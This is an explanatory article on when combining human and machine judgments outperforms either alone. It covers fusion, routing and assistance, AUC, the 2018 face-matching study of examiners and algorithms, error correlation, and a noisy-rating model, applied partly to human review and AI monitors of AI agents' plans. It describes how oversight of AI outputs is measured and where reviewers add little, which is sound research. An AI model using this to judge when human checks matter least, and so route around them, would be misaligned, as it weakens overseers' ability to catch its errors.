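# When human and machine judgments combined beat either alone in oversight tasks

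## What combining judgments means and how it is measured

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means having people check what an AI system produces or plans to do, to catch its mistakes. This clearly makes sense when people are more accurate than the system, but often they no longer are. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) put 952 questions on science, facts, long texts and deception to paid online participants and to GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025. The model got 68.9% right, while the participants got 43.5% right individually and 49.9% when up to three of them voted.

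A reviewer who is wrong more often than the model under review can still be right on some of the cases the model gets wrong. A good method of combining their judgments might then beat both, though sometimes it is sensible to ignore the reviewer. Whether the combination does better depends on the method and on what the result is compared with.

An oversight task here is a judgment about an AI system's output that has a right answer, such as whether a sentence is true. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) asked people with web access to check individual sentences from answers by the company's Gemini models. The raters chose among several verdicts, which the researchers reduced to "accurate" and "inaccurate". The researchers counted "can't confidently assess" as an error.

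Another question a judge may face is whether a planned action is unsafe. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) includes a task in which the judge reads an assignment for a household robot and decides whether the robot should carry it out or refuse. The judge can err by letting a dangerous assignment through or by blocking a harmless one. Plain accuracy gives both errors the same weight, a weakness of nearly all the numbers in this field.

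### One case, three ways to combine

In a hypothetical case, an AI agent that looks after a company's servers plans to delete a folder of old backups. A human reviewer and a monitoring model each rate the plan from 1 (certainly safe) to 7 (certainly unsafe) without seeing the other's rating. The reviewer gives it a 7 and the model gives it a 2.

Fusion means averaging the two independent ratings. Here the average is 4.5, just above the midpoint of 4, so the plan counts as unsafe and the folder is not deleted. The result depends on how strongly each rater feels. If the reviewer had given a 5, the average would have been 3.5 and the deletion would have gone ahead.

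Routing means applying a rule that decides, case by case, whether the human's or the machine's answer counts. Suppose the model's answer counts unless its rating is within one point of the midpoint. The model's 2 is two points away, so its answer counts and the agent deletes the folder. The reviewer's 7 doesn't affect the outcome, so nobody needed to ask for it. Routing is appealing partly because it saves human time in cases like this.

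Assistance means showing the person machine output before the person judges. The reviewer now sees the model's rating of 2 along with a reason, such as that a newer backup holds the same files. The reviewer might accept this and answer 3, or might check the newer backup, find it incomplete, and answer 7 with better grounds than before. Either way, the reviewer never gives an unaided rating, so none is available for averaging or routing afterwards.

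So the same two judges can stop the deletion or allow it, depending on the procedure. No procedure is guaranteed to be right. If the newer backup is complete, routing gave the correct answer and fusion raised a false alarm. Ranking the procedures requires scoring them on many cases with known answers.

Terms vary between papers. Jain and colleagues use "hybridization" for both averaging and routing, because both work on judgments that people and machines made independently. In *Unlocking the power of partnership*, a study of face recognition, Phillips, Jeckeln and colleagues (2025) distinguish independent fusion from "social fusion", in which two people discuss a case and agree on an answer. They note that earlier face studies found similar gains from both. "Fusion" without a qualifier means independent fusion.

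Routing can only return an answer that one of the two judges already gave, so it cannot be right when both are wrong. Assistance does not have this limit, at least in principle. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) points out that when a question has more than two possible answers, people and machines that exchange information can end up with one that neither first proposed.

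### Better than whom?

A claim that humans and machines "do better together" is incomplete without a stated comparison. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) illustrates this with an experiment in which people saw an AI's prediction and then made their own decision. When the task was to spot fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and people with the AI's prediction 69%. The combination was 14 points more accurate than people alone but 4 points less accurate than the AI alone. When the same design was used with bird photographs, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and the two together 90%.

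The hotel result is augmentation, which means that a human with machine help is more accurate than the human alone, whether or not the machine alone would do better still. The bird result is complementarity, which Vaccaro and colleagues call synergy. It means that the combination is more accurate than the better single source, whether that is the human or the machine. *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) gives the usual formal version, in which the team's error must be strictly lower than the lower of the two individual errors.

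The right baseline for combined accuracy is the accuracy of the better judge alone, because anyone who has measured both judges can use just the better one. In the hotel task, the AI alone was 73% accurate, while reviewers with AI help were 69% accurate. A report that AI help had raised reviewers' accuracy by 14 points would be true, but it would mislead a manager deciding whether to pay for the reviews.

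Augmentation is still the right thing to measure where a machine may not decide alone, for which Vaccaro and colleagues mention legal, ethical and safety reasons. If a human has to sign the verdict anyway, what matters is whether help improves the human's verdicts. Whether the human or the machine is the better judge is decided for a task as a whole, by testing both on cases with known answers. The machine was better on hotel reviews and the human on birds. Choosing the better judge for each case separately would already be a way of combining them, called routing.

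### Votes, ratings and AUC

Human accuracy depends on whether raters are scored individually or as a group. In the study by Jain and colleagues, individual raters judged 75.1% of the sentences correctly. Taking the most common verdict on each sentence, from an average of 5.5 raters, raised accuracy to 80.6%. Their AI rater reached 87.7%, which was nearly 13 points above the individual raters and 7 above the group verdict.

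A majority vote cancels errors that raters make independently. If five raters were each right 75% of the time and erred independently, their majority would be right about 90% of the time. The real panels fell well short of that, most likely because many raters misjudged the same sentences. Voting cannot correct a shared error, and it can slightly lower accuracy where most people are wrong. Xu and colleagues found that when people judged from transcripts whether an AI agent was behaving suspiciously, individuals were right 43.8% of the time and majorities 42.2%.

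Differences in panel size can also make a comparison misleading. On one fact-finding task, Shi and colleagues at first had about seven ratings per question from people working without help and about three from people with AI help. The larger panels' votes were more accurate simply because they combined more ratings, which made AI help appear to reduce accuracy when it actually improved it. Shi and colleagues then excluded the surplus older ratings. In the DeepMind study, the AI rater's verdict was the most common one among up to 50 runs of the same model, so "AI alone" was also a kind of panel.

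A vote doesn't record how sure each voter was. Face-matching studies capture this by asking people for ratings, typically on a five- or seven-point scale from "sure they are different people" to "sure they are the same". An algorithm also scores how similar two images are, but on its own scale. Phillips and colleagues therefore rescale the machine's scores to the human range before averaging them with the human ratings. If the machine's scores run from 10 to 50 and the human scale from 1 to 5, a score of 20 is a quarter of the way up its range and becomes a 2.

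Ratings need a measure of accuracy that does not depend on where each person draws the line between "same" and "different". The standard one is AUC, short for area under the curve. It is the chance that a randomly chosen "same" pair gets a higher "same" rating than a randomly chosen "different" pair, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. Here are invented ratings for five pairs of photographs, where 7 means "surely the same person":

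| Pair | Truth | Person | Algorithm | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | same | 7 | 3 | 5 |
| B | same | 5 | 6 | 5.5 |
| C | same | 3 | 7 | 5 |
| D | different | 5 | 4 | 4.5 |
| E | different | 2 | 1 | 1.5 |

Three "same" pairs and two "different" pairs make six comparisons. The person rates A above both D and E, B equal to D and above E, and C below D but above E. Counting the tie as half, that is 4.5 out of 6, an AUC of 0.75. The algorithm gets only one comparison wrong, A against D, and scores 5 out of 6, or 0.83. In the averaged column, every "same" pair is above every "different" pair, so the AUC is 1.0. Phillips and colleagues define the benefit of fusion as the fused AUC minus the AUC of the better judge, which is again the better-single-source baseline. Here the benefit is 0.17.

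Now imagine a more cautious person who ranks the pairs in the same order but rates them 4, 3, 2, 3 and 1. If any rating above the midpoint of 4 counts as "same", the first person gets three of the five pairs right, while the cautious person calls all five "different" and gets two right. Their AUC is identical because AUC depends only on the order of the ratings. *Methods of determining optimal cut-point of diagnostic biomarkers* (Hassanzad and Hajian-Tilaki, 2024), a review of the same measure in medical testing, states that any rescaling that preserves the order leaves AUC unchanged.

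Averaging, by contrast, is affected by how people use the rating scale. Averaging the cautious person's ratings with the algorithm's gives an AUC of 0.92, not 1.0, because the cautious ratings have less influence on the result. This matters in practice because real experts use scales differently. *Forensic facial examiners versus super-recognizers* (Hahn, Tang and colleagues, 2022) found that forensic facial examiners, professionals who compare face images in detail, often for use in court, used all seven points of the scale. The ratings of super-recognizers, people with an exceptional natural ability to recognise faces, clustered at the confident ends.

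AUC also doesn't set the threshold for a yes-or-no decision, which a court or a border officer needs. It isn't a percentage of correct answers either, so a gap of 0.09 in AUC between a person and an algorithm is not equivalent to a gap of 9 percentage points in accuracy on a fact-checking task.

### Why start with faces

Face matching has little to do with language models, but it is useful for studying how people and machines combine because test makers know who is in each photograph and can make the task hard without making the answer doubtful. The tests described in *Selecting police super-recognisers* pair images of one person taken by different cameras, often years apart, and use face recognition software to find lookalikes for the pairs that show different people. Answer keys for oversight tasks are less reliable. Shi and colleagues accepted datasets whose reference answers were at least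 90% accurate, so up to one answer in ten could be wrong, which is a concern when the effect under study is only one or two percentage points.

Human skill also varies widely. On the 2018 test that supplies much of the evidence, individual scores ranged from chance level to perfect, as co-author David White reports in UNSW's *Combining the facial recognition decisions of humans and computers* (2018). Researchers can therefore pair one algorithm with people who score far below it, level with it and above it.

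Face recognition algorithms improved very fast. In an earlier comparison, NIST, the US standards agency, had found trained examiners far more accurate than computers. *Face Recognition Accuracy of Forensic Examiners, Superrecognizers, and Face Recognition Algorithms* (2018) then tested algorithms from 2015 to 2017. The 2015 algorithm did about as well as an average student and the 2016 algorithm about as well as fingerprint examiners, according to Forensic Magazine's *Who is Better at Face Recognition*. The newest scored above the median forensic facial examiner in the 2018 paper's results. Reviewers of AI systems are now going through the same change, but the correct answers in their work are less certain.

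Face identification can mean either of two tasks. In pair matching, the judge sees two images and says whether they show one person. In a candidate-list search, software compares one image with a large database and returns the most similar faces, and a human decides which face, if any, shows the same person. Searching a list is much harder. In *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition*, seven super-recognizers scored 97% on pairs and 76% on lists. Forensic examiners scored 90% and 69%, and students scored 82% and 46%. White cites an earlier study in which the average person chose the wrong face from such lists 40% of the time.

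The jobs also differ in how the machine takes part. With pairs, the person and the algorithm can rate the same images independently, and fusing their ratings takes only simple arithmetic. With a candidate list, the software chooses the faces that the person reviews. Every wrong face on the list is one that the software found similar, and if it missed the right person, the reviewer cannot correct the error from the list. List review is therefore a form of assistance, and a good fusion result on pairs does not necessarily apply to it.

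## The 2018 face-matching test of examiners, super-recognizers and algorithms

Earlier tests of forensic facial examiners showed them each pair of faces for 30 seconds at most. Real casework takes days or weeks and involves software for measuring and adjusting images. For *Face Recognition Accuracy of Forensic Examiners, Superrecognizers, and Face Recognition Algorithms*, researchers from NIST and three universities therefore gave examiners three months to compare 20 pairs of photographs and let them use their own laboratories' tools. Examiners had said beforehand that they were willing to compare that many pairs in that time.

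The 57 examiners came from five continents. The researchers also tested 30 facial reviewers, who make faster and less rigorous comparisons, for instance to find leads in a criminal case, and 13 super-recognizers, who had either qualified on a standard test or worked in the role for a police force. The two control groups were 53 fingerprint examiners, who had forensic training but no training with faces, and 31 students, who represented the general public.

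The students took the test in a single session without tools, while everyone else had three months and could use image software. The gap between the students and the face examiners therefore reflects time and equipment as well as skill. The fingerprint examiners are the fairer comparison because they had the same time and access to software as the face examiners.

Participants rated each pair on a scale from −3 ("the observations strongly support that it is not the same person") to +3, which meant that the observations strongly supported that it was the same person. A rating of 0 meant that the images supported neither conclusion. The wording follows the scales that examiners use in their daily work.

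Four neural networks scored the same pairs. One was a publicly downloadable network from Oxford, dating from 2015, and the University of Maryland built the other three in 2016 and 2017. Each network turns a face into a list of numbers, 512 in the newest versions, and the similarity between two lists is the pair's score. The researchers checked that none of the networks had trained on images from the collection used in the test. Three of the paper's authors were co-inventors on a patent application covering parts of the two 2017 algorithms, so the team had a stake in how well those performed.

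### Scores of people and algorithms working alone

The table gives each group's median AUC and the share of its members who scored above the 95th percentile of students. The last column shows the median AUC when the researchers averaged the ratings of several people from the same group.

| Group | People | Median AUC alone | Above the 95th student percentile | Median AUC after averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
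| Forensic facial examiners | 57 | 0.93 | 53% | 1.0 with four people |
| Facial reviewers | 30 | 0.87 | 36% | 0.98 with ten |
| Super-recognizers | 13 | 0.83 | 46% | 1.0 with three |
| Fingerprint examiners | 53 | 0.76 | 17% | 0.97 with ten |
| Students | 31 | 0.68 | about 5% | 0.88 with ten |

The algorithms scored 0.68, 0.76, 0.85 and 0.96, in order of age.

Scores varied widely within the groups. Each of the three specialist groups had at least one member who scored below the median student, and every group except the students had at least one member with a perfect score. David White told UNSW that this is a problem because often just one examiner presents a face identification in court. The court cannot tell from the job title whether that examiner scores 0.95 or 0.65.

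The best algorithm was more accurate than 73% of the 100 face specialists, but 35% of the examiners (about 20) and 3 of the 13 super-recognizers were more accurate than the algorithm. The baseline that a combination has to beat is therefore the examiner's own accuracy for about one examiner in three, and the algorithm's accuracy for most of the rest.

AUC doesn't measure how confident people were when they were wrong, and confident errors do the most damage in court. The researchers therefore counted +3 ratings for pairs that showed different people and −3 ratings for pairs that showed the same person. Examiners gave a +3 in 0.9% of their judgments of different-person pairs (about 4 of 456) and a −3 in 1.8% of their judgments of same-person pairs (about 12 of 684). Students made both errors much more often. Super-recognizers gave different-person pairs a +3 about as rarely as examiners did,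 but were more likely to give same-person pairs a −3.

Forensic training of any kind seems to make people less willing to use the extreme ratings. As a group, the examiners, reviewers and fingerprint examiners used them less than the super-recognizers and students did. The examiners therefore made few confident errors partly because they were cautious, which is a drawback if it leads them to state a correct identification less strongly in court.

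### Averaging a person's rating with an algorithm's score

The researchers never asked anyone to work with a machine. They combined the answers afterwards, in three steps.

They began by rescaling the algorithm's scores to the human range, for which Phillips and colleagues give this formula:

rescaled score = (s − s_min) / (s_max − s_min) × (h_max − h_min) + h_min

Here s is the algorithm's score for one pair, s_min and s_max are its lowest and highest scores, and h_min and h_max are the lowest and highest human ratings. If the human ratings run from −3 to +3, a score 90.3% of the way up the algorithm's range becomes 0.903 × 6 − 3, or 2.42.

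Next they averaged the rescaled score with one person's rating of the same pair. In an example from Phillips's slides, *Biometrics Human Examiner Overview*, the examiner's rating is 2 and the algorithm's rescaled score is 2.42, so the average is 2.21. They did this for all 20 pairs and computed a new AUC from the 20 averages. Repeating this for each of the 57 examiners gave 57 fused AUCs for each algorithm.

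When each examiner's ratings were averaged with the best algorithm's, the median AUC was 1.0, so at least half of these combinations ranked every same-person pair above every different-person pair. The median AUC for examiners alone was 0.93, and the algorithm alone scored 0.96. For a typical examiner, then, the combination beat both, which is complementarity and not only augmentation.

The paper's main statistical test instead compared one examiner plus the best algorithm with a baseline of two examiners, because a laboratory would otherwise add a second examiner. The examiner with the algorithm was more accurate.

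The weaker algorithms were less useful. Averaging an examiner with the other 2017 algorithm or with the 2016 one gave about the same accuracy as averaging two examiners. Adding the 2015 algorithm, which was about as accurate as the students, did not improve on a single examiner's accuracy. Adding the second-best algorithm to a team that already had the best one did not clearly improve accuracy.

Surprisingly, combining an examiner's judgments with the 2016 algorithm's helped as much as combining them with a second examiner's, even though the algorithm alone scored 0.76, far below the typical examiner. The researchers' explanation is that people and machines judge faces differently, so they make mistakes on the same pairs less often than two examiners do.

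Fusion also reduced confident errors. Averaging one person's ratings with the best algorithm's produced fewer such errors than averaging two people's ratings, which in turn produced fewer than one person's ratings alone. Part of the reduction is arithmetical, since an average is near an end of the scale only when both ratings are near that end.

The rescaling would be difficult to apply to real cases because the formula uses the algorithm's lowest and highest scores across a whole set of pairs. A laboratory with only one pair would have to fix that range in advance from other images.

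### How much 20 pairs can show

Twelve of the pairs showed the same person and eight showed different people, which gives 12 × 8 = 96 comparisons between a same-person pair and a different-person pair. Phillips and colleagues give the best algorithm's exact AUC as 0.9583, or 92 out of 96. So it got four comparisons wrong, while the median examiner got about seven wrong.

A single pair of photographs could account for all four misordered comparisons. If the algorithm scored one pair of lookalikes above four of the same-person pairs and ordered the rest correctly, its AUC would be 0.9583. A second such error would have lowered the AUC to 88 out of 96, or 0.92, and put the best algorithm below the median examiner.

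The same arithmetic affects the fusion result. All 57 teams include the same algorithm, which gets the same four comparisons wrong. If most examiners could correctly judge whichever pair had misled it, most teams would reach 1.0 together. Because all 57 examiners judged the same few hard images, their answers are much better evidence of how examiners vary than of how the result would hold up on new images.

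The comparison with pairs of examiners has a related weakness. The researchers formed all 1,596 possible pairs from 57 people and compared the pairs' AUCs with those of the 57 human-machine teams, using a test that assumes independent observations. The pairs are not independent, because each examiner appears in 56 of them. The paper's p-value for the difference, less than one in a million, is therefore too low, although the gap in accuracy may well be real. When Hahn and colleagues later measured agreement within the same pairs, they rejected the standard tests because of this overlap and resampled the images instead.

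The test also can't separate the top-scoring combinations, because they all reached the maximum score. Four examiners together, three super-recognizers together, and one examiner paired with the best algorithm each had a median of 1.0. A harder or longer test might separate them.

The way the researchers chose the images may also have helped the human side. They started from 9,307 photographs of 507 people, taken at the University of Notre Dame during one academic year. Twelve of the 20 pairs came from a pool that was hard for both older software and students. The other eight came from a pool on which leading algorithms of 2006 had failed completely, scoring photographs of the same person as less alike than photographs of different people. (These eight need not be the eight different-person pairs. The numbers just happen to match.)

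Because so many of the test's cases were picked for the failures of earlier algorithms, it gives people more chances to correct a machine than ordinary casework would. The best of the 2017 algorithms got 92 comparisons right, so they plainly didn't share most of the old weakness. Still, if they had inherited even a little of it, the gain from adding a person would look larger here than elsewhere. Selecting pairs that students got wrong would make the gain look smaller. I don't expect these effects to cancel exactly, and the size of the gain is the finding least likely to carry over to other images.

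The photographs were also frontal and fairly clear, unlike most surveillance footage. The researchers called for further tests with poor images, other viewpoints and more varied groups of faces. Phillips reports one such test, in which people had up to 30 seconds for each pair. Fourteen examiners of Caucasian ancestry beat Caucasian students on Caucasian faces but did not do significantly better than them on East Asian faces.

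No examiner saw an algorithm's score before answering, so the result supports averaging independent ratings but may not hold when people see the algorithm's answer first.

### The earlier fusion experiments of 2006 and 2007

The idea of averaging people's judgments with those of face algorithms was about a decade old by 2018. In *Fusing Face-Verification Algorithms and Humans*, O'Toole, Abdi and colleagues (2007) tested seven algorithms from a public competition on pairs of photographs taken under different lighting. People rated the same pairs on a five-point scale. Three of the algorithms were more accurate than the people.

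The researchers weighted the sources by regression instead of taking a plain average. They fitted the weights to pairs with known answers, then tested them on pairs left out of the fitting. *Face Recognition by Humans and Machines* (O'Toole, 2011) reports an error rate of 0.12 for the best algorithm alone, 0.06 for all seven algorithms combined, and 0.003 when the human ratings were added as if they were an eighth algorithm.

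The middle figure makes this a more demanding test than a comparison with one machine. Some of the benefit of adding a person could come from having another opinion, which a second algorithm could supply more cheaply. Here the best algorithm had already been combined with six others, and adding the human ratings still removed nearly all of the remaining error.

A companion paper, O'Toole, Jiang and colleagues' *Fusing Individual Algorithms and Humans Improves Face Recognition Accuracy* (2006), paired single people with single algorithms. Error fell by 47% on average compared with the algorithm alone. This is an easier baseline to beat than the more accurate member of each pair, because several of the algorithms were no more accurate than people. The best weighting of person and machine varied widely between pairs, and the researchers concluded that no single weighting suits everyone.

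The 2018 team nevertheless gave both judges equal weight. They had little choice, because weights fitted to only 20 pairs would mostly reflect chance. Equal weights are also easier to explain in court, but the earlier work suggests they may lose some accuracy when one judge is much better than the other.

### Examiners and super-recognizers reach similar accuracy differently

The 2018 researchers found no statistically significant difference between examiners and super-recognizers, despite medians of 0.93 and 0.83. With only 13 super-recognizers, the test could easily have missed a real difference. But the two groups' scores overlapped heavily. The test statistic in Hahn and colleagues' paper implies that if one person were drawn at random from each group, the odds on who scored higher would be only about 55 to 45.

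*Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition*, by Alice Towler, David White and colleagues, reports a larger comparison. It used a 2018 proficiency test for European forensic laboratories, with 13 same-person and 7 different-person pairs. The 16 examiners averaged an AUC of 91.0%, the 37 super-recognizers 88.0%, the ten neural networks 87.6% and the 106 novices 76.2%. Examiners reported spending an average of 8.7 hours on the 20 pairs, and super-recognizers 1.1 hours.

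Super-recognizers and examiners differ more clearly under time limits. Towler and colleagues compared seven super-recognizers with examiners from an earlier study. With two seconds per pair, super-recognizers were very accurate, while examiners did no better than students. Examiners did better than students only when they had 30 seconds. *Selecting police super-recognisers* likewise found super-recognizers far ahead of examiners at two seconds. Examiners are known for comparing faces feature by feature (*Information sampling differences supporting superior face identity processing ability*), which takes time, whereas super-recognizers seem to get most of the information they need at a glance.

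In the 2018 data, examiners' most common ratings were +2 or −2, while super-recognizers' were +3 or −3. Hahn and colleagues also found that examiners agreed with one another more than super-recognizers did (0.48 against 0.26, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Low agreement makes a single super-recognizer's verdict harder to rely on. It may also help explain why averaging two super-recognizers' ratings raised the median from 0.83 to 0.98, since averaging cancels more errors when people disagree.

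In the European test, nearly a third of super-recognizers' errors were confident false matches, and examiners made none. In the 2018 test, super-recognizers' confident mistakes were mainly rejections of true matches. Super-recognizers tended to give extreme ratings in both tests, and in the European test they answered "inconclusive" only 0.3% of the time, compared with 9.1% for examiners. The direction of their errors seems to depend on the images or on which super-recognizers took part.

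These habits give super-recognizers more weight than examiners in an average. If an algorithm's rescaled score is +2, averaging it with a super-recognizer's −3 gives −0.5, while averaging it with an examiner's −1 gives +0.5.

It is still unclear whether training makes examiners cautious. Cautious people may be more likely to become examiners, and none of the super-recognizers in the 2018 study had forensic training. Police super-recognizers in the European test were even more inclined than civilian ones to answer "same person", so police work evidently doesn't produce caution by itself.

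Towler and colleagues also repeated the fusion experiment. Combinations of people and networks reached AUCs of 92% to 99% and nearly always beat combinations of people alone or networks alone. The researchers chose the strongest networks by their scores on the same test, which favours the combinations somewhat, though they say the pattern held for almost all ten networks. This is the best support for the 2018 finding because it comes from different images and algorithms, although it adds only another 20 pairs.

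In the proficiency test, 19 laboratories submitted group answers, which averaged 97.4% accuracy. The groups had about three members on average, and nobody recorded how they reached their decisions. Averaging the answers of two or three experts who had worked separately gave similar accuracy, so much of the laboratories' advantage could come from pooling opinions rather than from discussion.

### Face algorithms since 2017

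The best algorithm in the 2018 study is now old. NIST found that at least 30 developers had algorithms in 2018 that outperformed the most accurate one from late 2013. NIST runs two ongoing evaluations, one for matching pairs and one for searching large databases, and updated both in August 2025, according to Biometric Update's *ROC highlights facial recognition algorithm's consistent performance in NIST tests*.

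In August 2026 the French company IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced top results in NIST's evaluation of database searches. The mugshot tests included a database of 12 million people, according to ID Tech Wire's *IDEMIA reports top placements in latest NIST face recognition tests* (2026), and the company said its errors on visa photographs had fallen by more than 40% since its 2025 entry.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* puts the error rate in NIST's evaluations at about one in 1,000, depending on conditions, when subjects cooperate and photographs are controlled. Accuracy is much lower, and harder to measure, on surveillance images.

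None of these figures can be compared with an AUC of 0.96. The 2018 pairs were among the hardest the researchers could find, while a NIST evaluation uses huge numbers of mostly ordinary photographs and ranks algorithms against one another, without human judges. An error rate of one in 1,000 on passport-style images is therefore not evidence of how a 2026 algorithm would do on the 20 pairs, or of whether an examiner would still improve its results. Better algorithms do raise the baseline, however, and people have not improved nearly as fast. When Phillips and colleagues reanalysed the 2018 data, they found that the benefit of fusion shrinks as the gap in accuracy between person and machine grows.

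## Why a second judgment can improve on the better one

A person who is less accurate than a machine can only add something on the cases the machine gets wrong. Counting those cases means scoring both judges on the same items and sorting the results into four cells: both right, only the human right, only the machine right, and both wrong. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, give such counts for seven medical studies. In the largest, 21 endoscopists diagnosed 504 video clips of bowel lesions, first on their own and then again after seeing an AI's diagnosis. Their first answers and the AI's fall into the four cells like this:

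| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor right | 6,637 (62.7%) | 1,494 (14.1%) |
| Doctor wrong | 1,078 (10.2%) | 1,371 (13.0%) |

The opportunity is the share of cases in which the human is right and the machine is wrong, which was 14.1% here, and the risk is the share in which the reverse is true, which was 10.2%. On their own, the doctors were right in 76.9% of cases and the AI in 72.9%.

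An oracle is an imaginary router that picks the correct answer whenever either source has it. It would get 9,209 of these cases right, compared with 8,131 for the doctors alone. The difference of 1,078 is the number of cases that only the AI got right.

This holds generally. The better source misses the cases that only the other source gets right, and those are all the oracle can add. If the human is the better source, they make up the risk, and if the machine is better, they make up the opportunity. The better source always has the larger of these two cells to itself, so the oracle adds the smaller one:

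oracle accuracy − accuracy of the better single source = the smaller of opportunity and risk

Shi and colleagues derive this formula and compare real routers with the ceiling it gives. On their safety tasks, the ceiling was 12.7 percentage points above the model alone.

The size of the cells depends on how often both judges are wrong on the same case, as well as on their overall accuracy. If the endoscopists' errors had been unrelated to the AI's, both would have been wrong on 6.3% of the cases (23.1% × 27.1%). Both were wrong on 13.0%. This surplus of 6.7 points reduces the opportunity, which would otherwise have been 20.8%, and reduces the risk by the same amount. Error correlation expresses the surplus on a scale where 0 means unrelated errors and 1 means errors on exactly the same cases. It is 0.36 for the endoscopists and their AI. Shi and colleagues found 0.41 between people and a language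 model, and 0.60 between two language models.

### Why being right on the machine's errors is not enough

Suppose a machine gets 900 of 1,000 yes/no questions right, and a second judge answers by flipping a coin. The coin will be right on about 50 of the machine's 100 errors, so the opportunity is 5% and the oracle scores 95%, five points above the machine. The coin's errors are also uncorrelated with the machine's.

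No real rule can gain those five points. The coin will be right on half of any group of cases a router assigns to it. The machine will be right on at least half of them too, because otherwise reversing its answers would work better than using the coin. Lucky guesses can therefore make up part of a measured opportunity and partly explain a low error correlation. Some unknown part of the 12.7% on safety tasks must be luck of this kind.

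An endoscopist's disagreement with the AI was evidence of an error, because it was nearly four times as common when the AI was wrong as when it was right. The endoscopists were right on 52% of the AI's errors, hardly better than chance if each diagnosis is a yes/no question, as Campagner and colleagues treat it. But they contradicted the AI on only 14% of the cases it got right, whereas random guesses would have contradicted it on half.

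Even so, knowing that the two disagreed was not enough to improve on the doctors. The doctors were right in 58% of the disagreements, so a rule based only on whether the two disagree should always follow the doctor, which gives the doctors' own accuracy. Two other simple rules are to diagnose disease when either judge sees it, or only when both do. According to Campagner and colleagues, the first can help when the disease is common and the second when it is rare. Otherwise, a combination needs a way to tell which judge is more likely to be right in a given disagreement, and the obvious candidate is confidence.

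For example, a reviewer might be right 70% of the time, however sure the machine is. The machine, whose percentages are reliable, gives a plan a 90% chance of being safe, or odds of 9 to 1, but the reviewer says it is unsafe. The reviewer would say this of 30% of safe plans and 70% of unsafe ones, so the objection multiplies the odds by 3/7, to about 3.9 to 1. The plan is still 79% likely to be safe, so the machine's answer should stand. If the machine had been only 60% sure, the same objection would have cut the chance to 39% and reversed the decision. A reviewer who flipped a coin would leave the odds unchanged, because the factor would be 50/50, or 1.

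So the human answer has to add information that the machine's answer and confidence don't already provide. That information also has to be strong enough to change the decision, at least when the goal is accuracy, though AUC can improve without any decision changing. The example makes the reviewer look more useful than real data usually do. Xu and colleagues found that many items the AI got wrong were also hard for people, and that the AI's confidence didn't reliably identify the cases where people would do better.

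A second judgment can occasionally be worth far more combined with the first than it is alone. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a disease that affects one person in 1,000. A doctor and an AI each detect 70% of true cases and raise a false alarm for 1% of healthy people. A single alarm means only a 6.5% chance of disease, which may be too low to justify treatment. If the two make their errors independently, alarms from both mean an 83.1% chance, which can justify treatment even when one alarm would not.

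### A model of two noisy ratings

How much a second judge can add depends on how accurate both judges are and how much their errors overlap. A simple model, standard in the study of perception, lets us calculate this. Suppose a person and a machine each rate pairs of photographs for likeness, and each rating reflects the truth plus noise that follows a bell curve. We scale each judge's ratings so that the noise has a standard deviation of 1. A judge's sensitivity, d, is then the gap between its average ratings for "same" and "different" pairs, so a judge with d = 0 is guessing.

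AUC follows directly from d. The rating of a random "same" pair exceeds that of a random "different" pair by d on average, with a standard deviation of √2, and AUC is the chance that this difference is positive. So

AUC = Φ(d/√2)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. A machine with d = 2 has an AUC of 0.921, and a person with d = 1.2 has an AUC of 0.802.

The third quantity is r, the correlation between the two judges' noise. An old photograph taken in bad light may make a "same" pair look different to both the person and the machine, and the more often this happens, the higher r is. The error correlation of the four cells is related to r but not interchangeable with it, because it describes right and wrong answers, while r describes ratings.

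If the two ratings count equally, the average has a signal of (dH + dM)/2 and noise with a variance of (1 + r)/2, where H stands for the human and M for the machine. Dividing the signal by the standard deviation of the noise gives the sensitivity of the average:

d(average) = (dH + dM) / √(2(1 + r))

Averaging improves on a more accurate machine only if this exceeds dM, which means

dH > (√(2(1 + r)) − 1) × dM

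If the person's noise is independent of the machine's, the person needs at least 41% of the machine's sensitivity for the combined judgment to beat the machine alone. The requirement rises to 73% when the noise is correlated at r = 0.5, and at r = 1 the person would have to be better than the machine.

Equal weights are rarely the best ones. The best weighting gives

d² = (dH² + dM² − 2r·dH·dM) / (1 − r²)

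and the person's share of the weight is proportional to dH − r·dM. When dH equals r·dM, the person's weight is zero and the result is the machine's own sensitivity. At that point the machine's rating already contains everything useful in the person's.

The table shows the AUC for dM = 2 and dH = 1.2 under three ways of weighting the ratings:

| | Independent noise (r = 0) | Shared noise (r = 0.5) |
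|---|---|---|
| Machine alone | 0.921 | 0.921 |
| Equal average | 0.945 | 0.904 |
| Weights that assume r = 0 | 0.950 | 0.915 |
| Ideal weights | 0.950 | 0.923 |

With independent noise, even the crude average is clearly better than the machine alone. With r = 0.5, the average is worse than the machine alone, although neither judge is less accurate than before. Averaging this person's ratings with this machine's helps only when r is below 0.28.

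The ideal weights don't help much with shared noise either. At r = 0.5 they give the machine seven times the person's weight and gain less than 0.002. Getting even that requires estimating r from a large set of cases with known answers, and a small error in the estimate could cancel the gain. In this example, the practical choice at r = 0.5 is to use the machine alone.

The formula makes the person's ideal weight negative when dH is less than r·dM. For example, a person who is only guessing (d = 0), but whose noise correlates at 0.5 with the machine's, would raise the AUC from 0.921 to 0.949. The person's rating measures the shared noise, so giving it a negative weight removes some of that noise from the machine's rating. Coin flips wouldn't help because their noise is unrelated to the machine's. This is mainly a curiosity, since an organisation is unlikely to tell its reviewers that it will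 count their warnings as reassurance, but it explains why more correlation isn't harmful in every formula.

### Tests of the model on pairs of people

The 41% limit first came up in research on how two people decide together. In *Optimally interacting minds*, Bahrami, Olsen and colleagues (2010) showed pairs of participants two displays of striped patches, each for 85 milliseconds, and asked which display contained a patch with slightly higher contrast. Each person answered alone, and if the two disagreed, they talked until they settled on an answer.

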